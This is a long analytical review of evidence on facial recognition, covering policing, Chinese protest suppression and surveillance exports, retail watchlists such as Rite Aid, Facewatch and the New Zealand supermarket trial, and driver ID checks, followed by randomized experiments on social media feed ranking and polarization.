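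The finding on violence is more plausible because homicide is rare enough for a small number of arrests to matter, particularly if the people arrested would have killed again or set off revenge attacks. But a police force that buys facial recognition may also buy number-plate readers or hire detectives in the same year, and the estimated effect of facial recognition would then include the effects of those changes.

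Cities that adopted the software earlier had larger falls in violence. The researchers conclude that the benefits grow with time, which could happen if officers learn to use the system and the photo gallery expands. But the earliest adopters also had the worst software, so it is odd that they gained most. They may have differed from later adopters in other ways.

A standard difference-in-differences calculation can also be wrong when cities adopt the software in different years and its benefits grow over time. Suppose the software lowers the homicide rate by one in its first year and by two in its second, and city A adopts it a year before city B. When B adopts it, B's rate falls by one, but A's rate falls by one more, so comparing the two shows no effect. This kind of error would hide part of a real benefit, so it is not a reason to dismiss the finding. Newer methods avoid comparing new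 adopters with cities like A that adopted earlier. *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), a student thesis on police facial recognition, applies one of these methods and discusses a possible reason for statistically insignificant results.

In another student thesis, Gao compared Chicago with Milwaukee and found no link between facial recognition and several types of crime, including homicide, assault and robbery. This is weak evidence against the larger study because, with only one city on each side, any other change in either city would look like an effect of the software.

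The evidence for a fall in violence is stronger than the evidence for a wider racial disparity, because the 24-year study compares cities with their own past, and the researchers report that tests of parallel trends supported this comparison. The study's reassuring result on race is weaker because it covers only violent offences, and the summary doesn't show how large an increase in disparity the study could have missed.

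### Unrest and police contracts in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, asked whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government suppress protest, and whether suppressing protest helps the companies that make the software. They collected 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from world news. They also searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those won by 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms. They then linked both sets of records to prefectures, the administrative level below provinces.

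Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When a prefecture had about 18 more incidents of unrest (one standard deviation), there were roughly 0.7 more police contracts (0.20 standard deviations) in the next three months. The average prefecture had only 2.4 incidents in three months, so the estimate depends heavily on a few places with very frequent unrest.

Something else, such as an economic boom, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore used the weather to isolate variation in unrest that had nothing to do with local politics. They combined 18 weather measurements, including rain, thunder and wind, with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. A statistical program then picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The most important was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere. When the researchers used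 only the part of unrest that these combinations predicted, the estimated effect on police contracts rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

This works only if the weather affects purchases solely through unrest. A storm could also damage the local economy and leave the police with less money, but the result barely changed when the researchers accounted for local income and government revenue. Weather alone, without the information about unrest elsewhere, did not predict purchases.

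### Whether the software reduced protest

The effect of the purchases on later unrest is harder to estimate, because police buy the software where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and his colleagues instead asked whether weather that usually brings people onto the streets had less effect where police already had more of the software. In simplified form, their equation is

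unrest = b₁ × S + b₂ × W + b₃ × (S × W) + other factors

Here S is the number of facial recognition contracts the local police had already signed and W measures how favourable the weather is to unrest, both in standard deviations from their averages. The estimates were about 0.92 for b₂ and −0.23 for b₃. The effect of favourable weather is therefore 0.92 where S is average and 0.69 where S is one standard deviation higher, a reduction of a quarter. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both the software and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone did not reduce unrest.

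In average weather, W is zero and only b₁ matters. The estimate of b₁ was below 0.01 in size, so more software made almost no difference to unrest. The study is therefore better evidence that facial recognition limits surges of unrest than that it lowers the usual level. The true reduction in average weather may be larger, since police tend to buy the software in troubled places. MIT News' *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* notes that the researchers acknowledge they "cannot directly estimate the effect" on unrest.

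The weather is close to random, but the stock of software is not, and prefectures that bought more of it may have had abler officials who handled complaints better. To check this, the researchers looked at facial recognition bought by public bodies other than the police, such as hospitals and schools. Its estimated effect was only −0.04, which could easily be due to chance. This is some evidence against the explanation, but the police estimate of −0.23 is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.12. If the two estimates are independent, they differ by only about one and a half standard errors, too little to be confident that the effects really differ. Other checks, including one that accounted for police hiring, left the main result nearly unchanged.

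News reports are an imperfect measure of unrest in a country that censors its press. If the police forces that buy facial recognition also keep protests out of the news, reports could fall even when unrest does not. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted local unrest. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, the three types of incident they counted, although censors would probably treat each type differently. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests.

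*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a more recent paper presented at a conference in August 2026, supports part of the finding with different data. It uses records of 136,330 protests in China and software counts of the surveillance cameras visible in 8.2 million street photographs. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. The number of cameras alone had no reliable effect across a city. Protests were rarer within 200 metres of the most heavily monitored spots, but some appeared to have moved 200 to 400 metres away.

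The authors' explanation, which fits both studies, is that cameras make people careful about where they gather, while facial recognition lets police find the organisers before a protest grows. However, the new study's city-level result is a correlation, and cities with strong security services might buy more facial recognition and also have fewer protests for other reasons.

### Contracts, new software and exports

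*AI-tocracy* also found that firms gained from this police work. The researchers counted a firm's first police contract as politically motivated if the prefecture had above-median unrest in the previous three months. In the two years after receiving such a contract, firms released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of these were for commercial customers, such as shops. Before the contracts, these firms had not released software any faster than others.

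Winning any government contract might help a firm, so the researchers also compared police contracts with contracts from other public bodies in equally troubled places. The police contracts led to about ten more products than the others. When the researchers adjusted for firm size and contract value, the difference fell to four and was no longer statistically significant. They consider this adjustment too strict, because money may be one way a police contract helps. The larger estimate therefore includes any benefit from the contracts' value, and cannot show that access to police data caused the difference.

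Counting software products is also a crude measure of innovation. Beraja and colleagues describe most of the products as small inventions that do not advance the state of the art. They found no sign that the contracts led rival facial recognition firms to produce less, but they could not tell whether the contracts drew engineers and money away from other kinds of AI.

Firms with politically motivated police contracts were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms with other government contracts, a large difference in an industry where few firms export. A second paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), found 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021, with China selling in 250 of them and the United States in 215.

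The researchers divided the buyers into mature democracies and a group of autocracies and weak democracies. China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a country in the second group than to a mature democracy, after allowing for its sales of other advanced technology. The margin of error is about 20 points either way, so the difference could be slight or very large. American sales did not favor autocracies and weak democracies in this way. These countries were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, while mature democracies were not.

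Among the 100 largest economies, the average mature democracy made 18 deals, compared with 8.5 for the average country in the other group, so this does not mean that autocracies buy most of the world's surveillance technology. The data come largely from company announcements and news reports, which may miss secret sales, and prices are known for only about 5% of the deals. The category is also broad, and includes a deal for a German company's security equipment on the bridge between Hong Kong and Macau.

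The purchases during unrest coincided with a decline in the quality of elections, but this is weak evidence that the technology caused the decline. A government that feels threatened may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time, and it could have harassed the opposition without the cameras.

### Whether people stay away from protests

Facial recognition could reduce protest because police arrest organisers or because ordinary people decide to stay at home. Counts of protests cannot distinguish between these explanations, so some researchers have asked people directly.

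*The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023) reports an experiment with over 500 students at two Chinese universities. Each student read about digital surveillance, surveillance by human informers, or neither, in connection with a campus issue. Reading about either kind of surveillance made students less willing to express political views or to protest. Reading about informers also reduced their trust in other people and their belief that the government was legitimate, whereas reading about digital surveillance had little effect on either. Xu concludes that governments can expand digital surveillance without provoking much resistance.

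The students' willingness to protest fell mainly because they expected fewer others to attend. A modest fear could therefore greatly reduce turnout. For example, 100 students might each be willing to join a protest only if they expected at least 60 others. If news of surveillance lowered everyone's estimate from 70 to 50, nobody would go, even if none had become more afraid of arrest.

Because the intentions people report in a survey can differ from what they actually do, Xu also studied a real event. In August 2015, explosions at the port of Tianjin killed 173 people, and online surveillance and censorship increased tenfold immediately afterwards. A national survey of nearly 11,000 people was under way at the time, and those who answered after the explosions were less confident that they could speak freely or petition the government. Confidence was also lower in provinces with more capacity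 for surveillance. The disaster itself may explain part of the change, as Xu accepts it may for a fall in the government's legitimacy. The surveillance was also mostly online, so the effect of face scanning in the street could be larger or smaller.

There is less evidence from democracies. In an interview quoted by the security professionals' association ASIS International, a Brooklyn imam said that some worshippers prayed at home because of a police camera outside the mosque. His account shows how surveillance can affect lawful activity, but not how many people stayed away, and it concerns a camera rather than facial recognition. *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* describes an experiment on support for a system that would use facial recognition, among other data, to identify people at an unauthorised protest. Support for the system does not show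 whether it would deter protesters, since someone could approve of it and still avoid a march.

To test the effect directly, researchers could tell a random half of a group's members that police planned to scan faces at a march, then compare turnout between the two halves. The announcement would have to be true, because otherwise the researchers would be using a lie to frighten people away from a lawful protest. None of these studies included such a test, so the size of the effect that Selinger and Hartzog fear is unknown.

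People may also change how they protest. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability*, a 2026 analysis from the Austrian research institute oiip, argues that protesters increasingly shield themselves from identification as surveillance makes being seen personally riskier. It leaves open whether such protests can become an effective alternative to mass demonstrations. If they can, a fall in street protests will overstate how much opposition facial recognition has suppressed.

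## Facial recognition in shops, phones, doorbells and glasses

Most people are far more likely to use facial recognition to unlock a phone than to encounter it at a protest. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that 131 million Americans use it every day, for example to open a phone or a banking app. Testing for differences in error rates between demographic groups would catch most of the possible problems with a phone lock, but far fewer of those with a shop's watchlist or a doorbell camera.

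### Phones and border checks

Someone unlocking a phone chooses to use the feature and looks straight at the camera, which makes their face easy to match. The ICO's *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance* contrasts this with live scanning in public because a phone's owner takes part directly and knows what the scan is for.

If a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner types a passcode, so a higher failure rate for one group is unfair but only a nuisance. Suppose a phone misses 0.1% of true matches for one group and 0.4% for another. Someone who unlocks it 50 times a day would need the passcode about once every 20 days in the first group and once every five days in the second.

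A false match is more serious than a failure to recognise the owner because it unlocks the phone for somebody else. NIST found a false match rate of one in 50 for older West African women, which would be alarming on a phone. Phone makers can set a much stricter threshold, and some phones also measure the depth of the face, but the NIST finding is still a good reason to test phones for differences in error rates between demographic groups.

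Some one-to-one comparisons are compulsory. The Federation of American Scientists reports that face checks at the US border are optional for citizens, whose photographs the government deletes after 12 hours, but mandatory for non-citizens, whose photographs it keeps for 75 years. The software could be equally accurate for both groups, and testing it for errors would not reveal this difference in treatment.

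### What Rite Aid did with its watchlist

From 2012 to 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops, mostly in large cities, without telling customers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, described the system in a 2023 complaint.

Shop staff uploaded pictures of people they believed had stolen or tried to steal. The pictures came from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories, and many were of poor quality. According to the FTC, the company told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the watchlist grew to tens of thousands of people. When the software matched a visitor to one of these people, it sent an alert to employees' phones. For most people on the list, the alert included instructions to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

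With so many faces on the list, the system produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, a single picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. Another picture, uploaded in the Bronx in May 2020, set off over 1,000 alerts in the following months, 99% of them in the Los Angeles area. Anyone reading a list of alerts could have spotted these faults, but the FTC says Rite Aid did not track false matches. The company also had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, even though its first supplier had expressly refused to vouch for it.

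Employees who trusted the alerts followed customers around, searched them (including an 11-year-old girl), ordered them to leave or accused them in front of their families.

False alerts were more likely in shops in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were. An error-gap test might have warned Rite Aid of this, but it would have missed where the company put its cameras. A passage of the complaint quoted by EFF says that about 80% of all Rite Aid shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, while about 60% of the shops with facial recognition were in other areas. Suppose the chain had 1,000 shops and put the software in 100 of them:

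| Largest group in the area | All shops | Shops with facial recognition | Share with facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Another group | 200 | 60 | 30% |

Shops in areas where another group was the largest were about six times as likely to have the system. Even if error rates had been the same for everyone, people who shopped in those areas would have faced more false accusations.

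The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the allegations. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*, Rite Aid called the system a pilot in a limited number of stores and said the pilot had ended more than three years earlier. In the quoted remarks, Rite Aid disputed the scale of the programme but did not explain the alerts.

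The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years and required it to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them. If the company used a similar system again, it would have to notify people it added to the watchlist, answer complaints in writing and shut the system down if it could not control the risks.

EFF argues that the system would have been wrong even if it had been perfectly accurate, because it treated everyone who walked in as a suspect. It wants a law requiring shops to get consent before they scan anyone's face. Thieves would refuse, so such a law would in practice end shop watchlists. People who think watchlists prevent violence against staff will think that goes too far.

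### Who gets barred from British shops

British retailers are adopting facial recognition quickly. Sainsbury's began a trial in two supermarkets in September 2025. By April 2026 it was using the technology in 40 and planned to reach up to 200 by the end of the year, according to its *Putting safety first* (2026). In November, Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026) reported that Tesco would adopt retrospective searches in 3,000 stores.

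Sainsbury's buys its system from Facewatch, a company that runs a watchlist for many retailers. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a post on an independent blog, describes how the list worked according to a legal complaint from 2022. Shop staff uploaded a picture and a short description of an incident, which could be up to two years old. They did not need a police report or a conviction, and nobody told the person in the picture. Other subscribing shops within eight miles in London, or 46 miles in very rural areas, then received the entry. Facewatch has since shortened the time it keeps some images.

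A mistake by one employee could therefore bar someone from shops whose staff had never seen them. The blog describes three recent cases:

| Shopper | Shop | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warren Rajah | Sainsbury's, London | An alert concerned someone else, and staff approached Rajah |
| Byron Long | B&M, Cardiff | Staff accused him of stealing £75 of goods on a visit when he had paid for his only item, a packet of cat treats |
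| Ian Clayton | Home Bargains | The system wrongly linked him to a shoplifting incident |

Facewatch said that Rajah was not on its database and blamed human error, according to Grocery Gazette's *Sainsbury's ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026). It also blamed human error in Long's case, and the Welsh news site Nation.Cymru reports that the user responsible lost access to the system. If these accounts are right, the software may have compared the faces correctly each time, so testing it for differences in error rates between groups would not have revealed a problem. Employees could still make such mistakes more often with some groups than with others. To find out, shops would need to record each time staff wrongly approach someone, along with that person's race and sex.

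Innocent people can find it hard to get off the list. Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph to establish that he was not on it. Clayton rang the number on a Facewatch poster and heard a recording telling him to send an email. A man wrongly ordered out of a Home Bargains said in TechRadar's *'Shaking from head to toe'* that he was afterwards "scared to go into a shop".

SmarterArticles reports that the ICO told Facewatch in 2022 that it had breached data protection law in several ways, including on fairness and children's rights, but took no enforcement action. In August 2026 another customer was wrongly barred from a Sainsbury's. Sainsbury's continued its rollout of facial recognition, according to Neerman (2026) in *Sainsbury's sticks with facial recognition despite "false shoplifter" controversy*.

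Sainsbury's describes Facewatch as 99.98% accurate. As with the Met's error rates, the meaning depends on whether the errors are a share of visitors or of alerts. If two in every 10,000 visitors set off a false alert, a busy supermarket would have about one a day. Under either reading, the figure doesn't count people whom staff falsely accused and added to the watchlist.

Businesses can also use an accurate system to exclude people who have done nothing wrong. In 2022 the company that owns Madison Square Garden in New York used facial recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing it, and the software identified them correctly. The Federation of American Scientists reports that many shops also use the technology to study how customers move around.

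### Whether watchlists reduce theft and violence

Theft and abuse of staff are real problems for shops. In *We must put safety first in our stores* (2026), Sainsbury's cites a union survey in which 77% of shop workers had faced verbal abuse and 53% had received threats. The company says that theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour fell by 46% in its two trial stores and that 92% of offenders did not return.

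These figures are weak evidence that the system worked. Sainsbury's does not describe a comparison with similar stores without the system, so the fall could be the end of a temporary spike. Some offenders may also have moved to nearby shops.

The 92% figure may also be too high if Sainsbury's uses the software to count who returns, because every returning offender the software misses is counted as having stayed away. If 16 of 100 offenders came back and the software recognised only half of them, the company would still report that 92% had not returned. To judge the trial's effect, it would also need to know how many offenders returned before the trial.

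Better evidence comes from New Zealand, where the supermarket co-operative Foodstuffs North Island tested facial recognition in 25 stores from February to September 2024 while the country's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, monitored the trial. The main figures come from the regulator's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* and the retailer's own summary, *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024).

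| New Zealand trial | |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned, including repeat scans | 225,972,004 |
| Alerts | 1,742 |
| Confirmed matches | 1,208 |
| Known approaches to the wrong person | 9 |
| Wrong people asked to leave | 2 |

Scarlatti, an analytics firm that Foodstuffs hired, estimated that the system reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%, or about 100 incidents. It attributed about half the reduction to staff approaching repeat offenders and the rest to deterrence. On these figures, the trial prevented roughly 11 serious incidents for each person wrongly approached, which many people would consider worthwhile.

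Both numbers in that ratio are uncertain. Mary Sagen, a critic of the trial, went through the regulator's full report and explains in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* that the original plan was to compare the 25 stores with others that did not use the technology. The comparison stores gradually stopped reporting regularly, so the evaluators relied more on changes over time. The stores were also not chosen at random. *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial*, by Consumer NZ, reports that the co-operative refused Consumer NZ's request for data and would not say how many incidents it had expected without the system.

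The count of nine wrong approaches may be too low. Sagen cites up to 13 cases in which staff skipped the required checks or found they had the wrong person, and another 104 in which their notes were unclear or incomplete. She treats all 117 as potential failures. This is the most pessimistic reading, since unclear or incomplete notes do not show that staff had the wrong person, but it can't be ruled out from the records. The evaluator thought the system had most likely made false approaches more common simply because staff approached more people.

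Foodstuffs said it had "gotten it right over 98% of the time" with its 1,742 alerts, but staff confirmed only 69% of them as matches. The 98% may instead be the share of alerts that did not lead staff to act on a wrong match.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) found that the trial complied with privacy law and was effective, but urged caution about the results. The regulator could not be completely confident that the software had no bias against Māori and Pacific people, because its makers had developed it overseas without training data for New Zealand's population. According to Sagen, the stores did not record the ethnicity or sex of people they misidentified, so the trial could not show whether the software was biased. A woman whom staff wrongly threw out of a Rotorua supermarket has taken a discrimination claim to a tribunal.

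The trial had stricter rules than Rite Aid or Facewatch. According to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025), two trained employees had to check each match, the watchlist was only for people whose behaviour had been seriously harmful, and stores could not add children or share their lists. The result is therefore modest evidence that a tightly limited watchlist can reduce violence, but a poor guide to the effects of a shared list that also covers petty theft.

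### Identity checks on drivers and couriers

Ride-hailing and delivery companies ask drivers to take a selfie, which software compares with the photograph on their account. This stops people from lending or renting their accounts to strangers who have not passed background checks. The software makes the same one-to-one comparison as a phone, but a missed match can stop a driver from working.

The Federation of American Scientists puts errors in easy, cooperative conditions at about one in 1,000. At that rate, a driver who takes one check a day for 250 working days a year would have a 22% chance of at least one failure in that year. If the rate for another group were four in 1,000, the chance would be 63%. These figures assume that failures are independent, but they may cluster, because a driver with a bad account photograph is likely to fail repeatedly.

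Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in England, lost access to his Uber Eats account in 2021 after problems with these checks. Britain's equality regulator and a drivers' union supported his discrimination claim, which Uber settled in 2024. Uber denied that automated face checks were the reason he lost access. Because the case was settled, no tribunal decided whether the software was biased.

Bias research is more useful for drivers' identity checks than almost anywhere else in daily life, because the main harm comes from errors and the people harmed want the software to recognise them. A company could look for bias by comparing how often genuine drivers in each demographic group fail the check. It could also reduce the harm without changing the software by letting drivers keep working while a person reviews a failed check.

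### Naming strangers

A face search engine compares a photograph with pictures gathered from the web. Clearview AI claims to hold more than 70 billion images. Under a 2022 settlement with the ACLU, it agreed not to sell access to its database to most private companies in the United States. PimEyes has offered face searches to the public.

Such large galleries make false matches hard to avoid. If comparisons were independent, searching a gallery of a billion people with at most a 1% chance of a false match would require a false match rate of about one in 100 billion. A user who trusts a wrong result could harass an innocent stranger, and comparing error rates across groups could show which groups face the most risk. But a correct result can be worse. If a man photographs a woman on a train to learn her name and workplace, she is safer if the product misses the match than if it works as promised.

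Amazon's Ring introduced Familiar Faces, a facial recognition feature for its doorbells, in the United States in December 2025. The owner labels frequent visitors, and the doorbell names them when they return. Amazon left the feature off by default and did not offer it in Illinois, Texas or the city of Portland, Oregon, which have laws restricting the collection of face data. Confusing a neighbour with a cousin does little harm, but a doorbell that recognises people accurately can build up a record of who visits a home and when. The owner has agreed to this, but the postman and the children's friends have not. A controlling partner could also use the record to monitor someone's visitors.

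Some companies have withdrawn such features. In November 2021 Facebook announced that it would stop automatically recognising people in the ordinary photographs that users uploaded, and would delete more than a billion face templates. It cited public concern and unclear rules, not a failure to recognise faces.

A company that leaves facial recognition out of a product can't prevent others from adding it. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, streamed video from Meta's camera glasses to a computer, which sent the faces to the search engine PimEyes and used other online tools to look up names and addresses. They tried it on strangers and did not release their code. Because the glasses supplied only the camera, testing them for differences in error rates between demographic groups would have revealed nothing. Removing the danger would have required limits on the search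 engine or on the personal records it led to.

### What people accept and what they do

Support for facial recognition depends heavily on who uses it and why. In June 2019 the Pew Research Center asked 4,272 American adults whether various uses were acceptable:

| Use | Acceptable |
|---|---|
| Police assessing security threats in public places | 59% |
| Landlords tracking who enters or leaves their buildings | 36% |
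| Companies tracking employees' attendance | 30% |
| Advertisers seeing how people respond to public displays | 15% |

In the same survey, 56% trusted the police to use the technology responsibly, compared with 36% for technology companies and 18% for advertisers. A single figure for "public support" would have hidden these differences. Opinions may have changed since.

The wording of survey questions matters too. In a survey by Sainsbury's, more than half of customers supported using the technology to protect people in stores, and nearly two thirds of its shoppers backed it for identifying repeat offenders. Both descriptions mention the benefit without saying that everybody else is scanned too. A survey of over 1,000 New Zealand adults found that 79% would accept facial recognition in shops even if it reduced harm by less than 1%. Yet Sagen notes that most people in the co-operative's own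 in-store survey said they would in principle prefer more security staff. The two findings are compatible, because people can accept a measure that is not their first choice.

Customers' behaviour seems to show even less resistance. Foodstuffs reported no detectable change in sales at its trial stores relative to its other stores, but this does not prove that customers approved. Only 67% of those surveyed knew that their store was using facial recognition, and the rest could not have chosen to avoid it. If 21% of customers objected and one in ten of those left, sales would fall by only about 2%, which might be too small to detect.

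People who object to face scanning may also have nowhere else to shop. Two companies dominate New Zealand's grocery trade, and Sagen points out that many towns offer effectively no choice of supermarket. Someone may oppose face scanning as national policy and still buy food at the only large shop nearby. Unlocking a phone with one's face is an even poorer guide to opinions on watchlists, since the phone's owner benefits from it and can turn it off.

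## Experiments and audits on feeds and adverts

The New Zealand shop trial became harder to interpret when its comparison stores stopped reporting regularly. Social media companies can avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen groups of users different versions of their software and comparing the results. Feeds and adverts also reach far more people than shop watchlists, which is one reason critics of bias research want them to get more attention. Most experiments on feeds have found small or undetectable political effects, while audits of adverts have found large differences in who sees them.

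### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens a social media app, the software first collects posts it could show, from accounts the person follows and often from strangers. A model trained on users' past behaviour predicts how likely this person is to like each post, comment on it or share it. The software then multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the post with the highest score first. In this invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 10:

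| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cousin's holiday photograph | 20% | 2% | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 |
| Angry post about an election | 8% | 6% | 0.08 + 0.60 = 0.68 |

The angry post comes first. If the company cut the weight of a comment to 2, the photograph would come first instead, scoring 0.24 to the post's 0.20. The same predictions would produce both rankings and could be perfectly accurate, so measuring the model's errors would not show whether the feed makes people more hostile. To find that out, researchers change the ranking for some users and later ask all the participants the same questions. Many of these studies measure affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political party than towards the other one.

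### The 2020 election experiments

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments around the 2020 US election. In one, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen users to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. After three months, their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes had not changed significantly.

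Another experiment examined the fear that people live in "echo chambers", where they hear only from those who agree with them. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users for three months. For about half of them, the feed gave a lower ranking to all content from friends, pages and groups that seemed to share the user's politics. Such sources supplied 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% for the others. None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and seven of the eight estimated effects were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero.

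Most of the replacement posts came from politically neutral sources. The share from opposing sources rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, so the experiment is a better test of seeing less agreement than of seeing more disagreement. Also, only about one in 14 of the posts a typical Facebook user saw was political.

A third experiment removed reshared posts. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that this reduced the amount of political news people saw but again had no detectable effect on polarization.

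### Meta's emergency changes

During the chronological-feed experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ordinary feed to limit the spread of false claims about election fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, even though the changes altered the feed used for comparison.

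The experiment found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ordinary feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election. If a user saw 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, they would see about 59 in the ordinary one. If the emergency changes had lowered that 59 by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary feed would have shown about 78 without them, and the difference between the feeds would have been 22% instead of 41%. The true correction could be smaller, because the drop began only on 3 November, nearly halfway through the experiment. It could also be larger, because a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the drop.

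The dispute matters less for the findings on attitudes. If Facebook's usual feed is more divisive than the one Meta ran that autumn, the experiment may have underestimated the effect of leaving the usual feed. The echo-chamber experiment is probably less affected, because both its groups used the ordinary feed with the same emergency changes.

More generally, Bagchi and colleagues point out that the academics had registered their plans in advance, but companies do not register changes to their algorithms, so a company could improve its feed while it knew researchers were studying it. Bagchi and colleagues offer no evidence that Meta did this.

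### Newer experiments on X and other platforms

Researchers have since found ways to experiment without a company's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder posts on X, formerly Twitter. A language model scored each political post from zero to eight, with one point for each hostile or antidemocratic attitude the post expressed, such as support for partisan violence. Posts with at least four points counted as polarizing.

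After a three-day baseline period, the extension changed feeds for seven days. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed polarizing posts far down the feeds of the treatment group. On a scale from 0 to 100, these users felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a group whose feeds had not changed. In a second experiment, with 529 people, it added polarizing posts, and users became 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could be from about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Users also reported less anger and sadness while reading the feed with polarizing posts pushed down, but the difference had disappeared in the survey afterwards.

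In its press release *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*, AAAS, the publisher of *Science*, calls the findings "direct causal evidence" of the effect of ranking. That description is fair, but the researchers designed the rankings themselves, so the study cannot show whether X's own algorithm makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would.

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 active American users of X to spend seven weeks on either its algorithmic or its chronological feed, chosen at random (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching feeds in either direction had no effect on affective polarization. But among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Of those who switched, 41%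 had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had almost no effect on views.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. The algorithm showed more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. By the end, even these users' chronological feeds contained more conservative posts. This could explain the results on Facebook and Instagram, where removing the algorithm would not have changed which accounts users had chosen to follow over the years.

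The explanation is plausible but unproven. No one in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Only 24% of participants were using the chronological feed at the start, and people who choose that feed may react differently to an algorithm.

The longest of these experiments ran for six months around the 2024 US election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and pushed down insults and outrage. Another added news from reliable sources with varied politics. Taken together, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. Time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by similarly small amounts. Users reported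 slightly worse experiences, mainly with the feeds that added news or challenged political stereotypes.

| Study | Users | Length | Change to the feed | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 | 3 months | Fewer like-minded sources | No detectable effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 727 | 7 days | Fewer polarizing posts | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
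| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | 7 weeks | Algorithm on or off | No detectable effect |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | 6 months | Five alternative rankings | Down 0.027 standard deviations |

The positive and null results are closer than they look. With an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, a randomly chosen person with an alternative feed would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person without one only about 50.8% of the time. Seven of the eight estimates that Nyhan and colleagues treated as showing no effect were within 0.03 of zero. Stray and colleagues point out that their feeds also narrowed the gap in warmth between the two parties by 1.5 degrees, enough to reverse about two and a half years of the average rise in the United States. This comparison makes the effect sound larger, mostly because polarization has grown slowly.

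### What a short experiment on individuals can miss

A small effect on one user does not guarantee a small effect on a country. Let d be the effect of a new feed on the person who gets it, and let s be the further effect on that person when everyone else gets it too. A small experiment compares people with the new feed to people without it, while nearly all their friends keep the old one. Then

effect measured in the experiment = d

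effect of changing the whole platform = d + s

About 231 million Americans used Facebook each month during the 2020 study, so an experiment on 23,377 of them could not have detected the effect on each user of changing everyone else's feed, however large it was. Friends might post less hostile material if their own feeds were calmer, and politicians and journalists might write differently if outrage no longer won them an audience. Stray and colleagues expect both changes to increase the benefit of their feeds, though people who post might also learn to imitate whatever the new ranking rewards.

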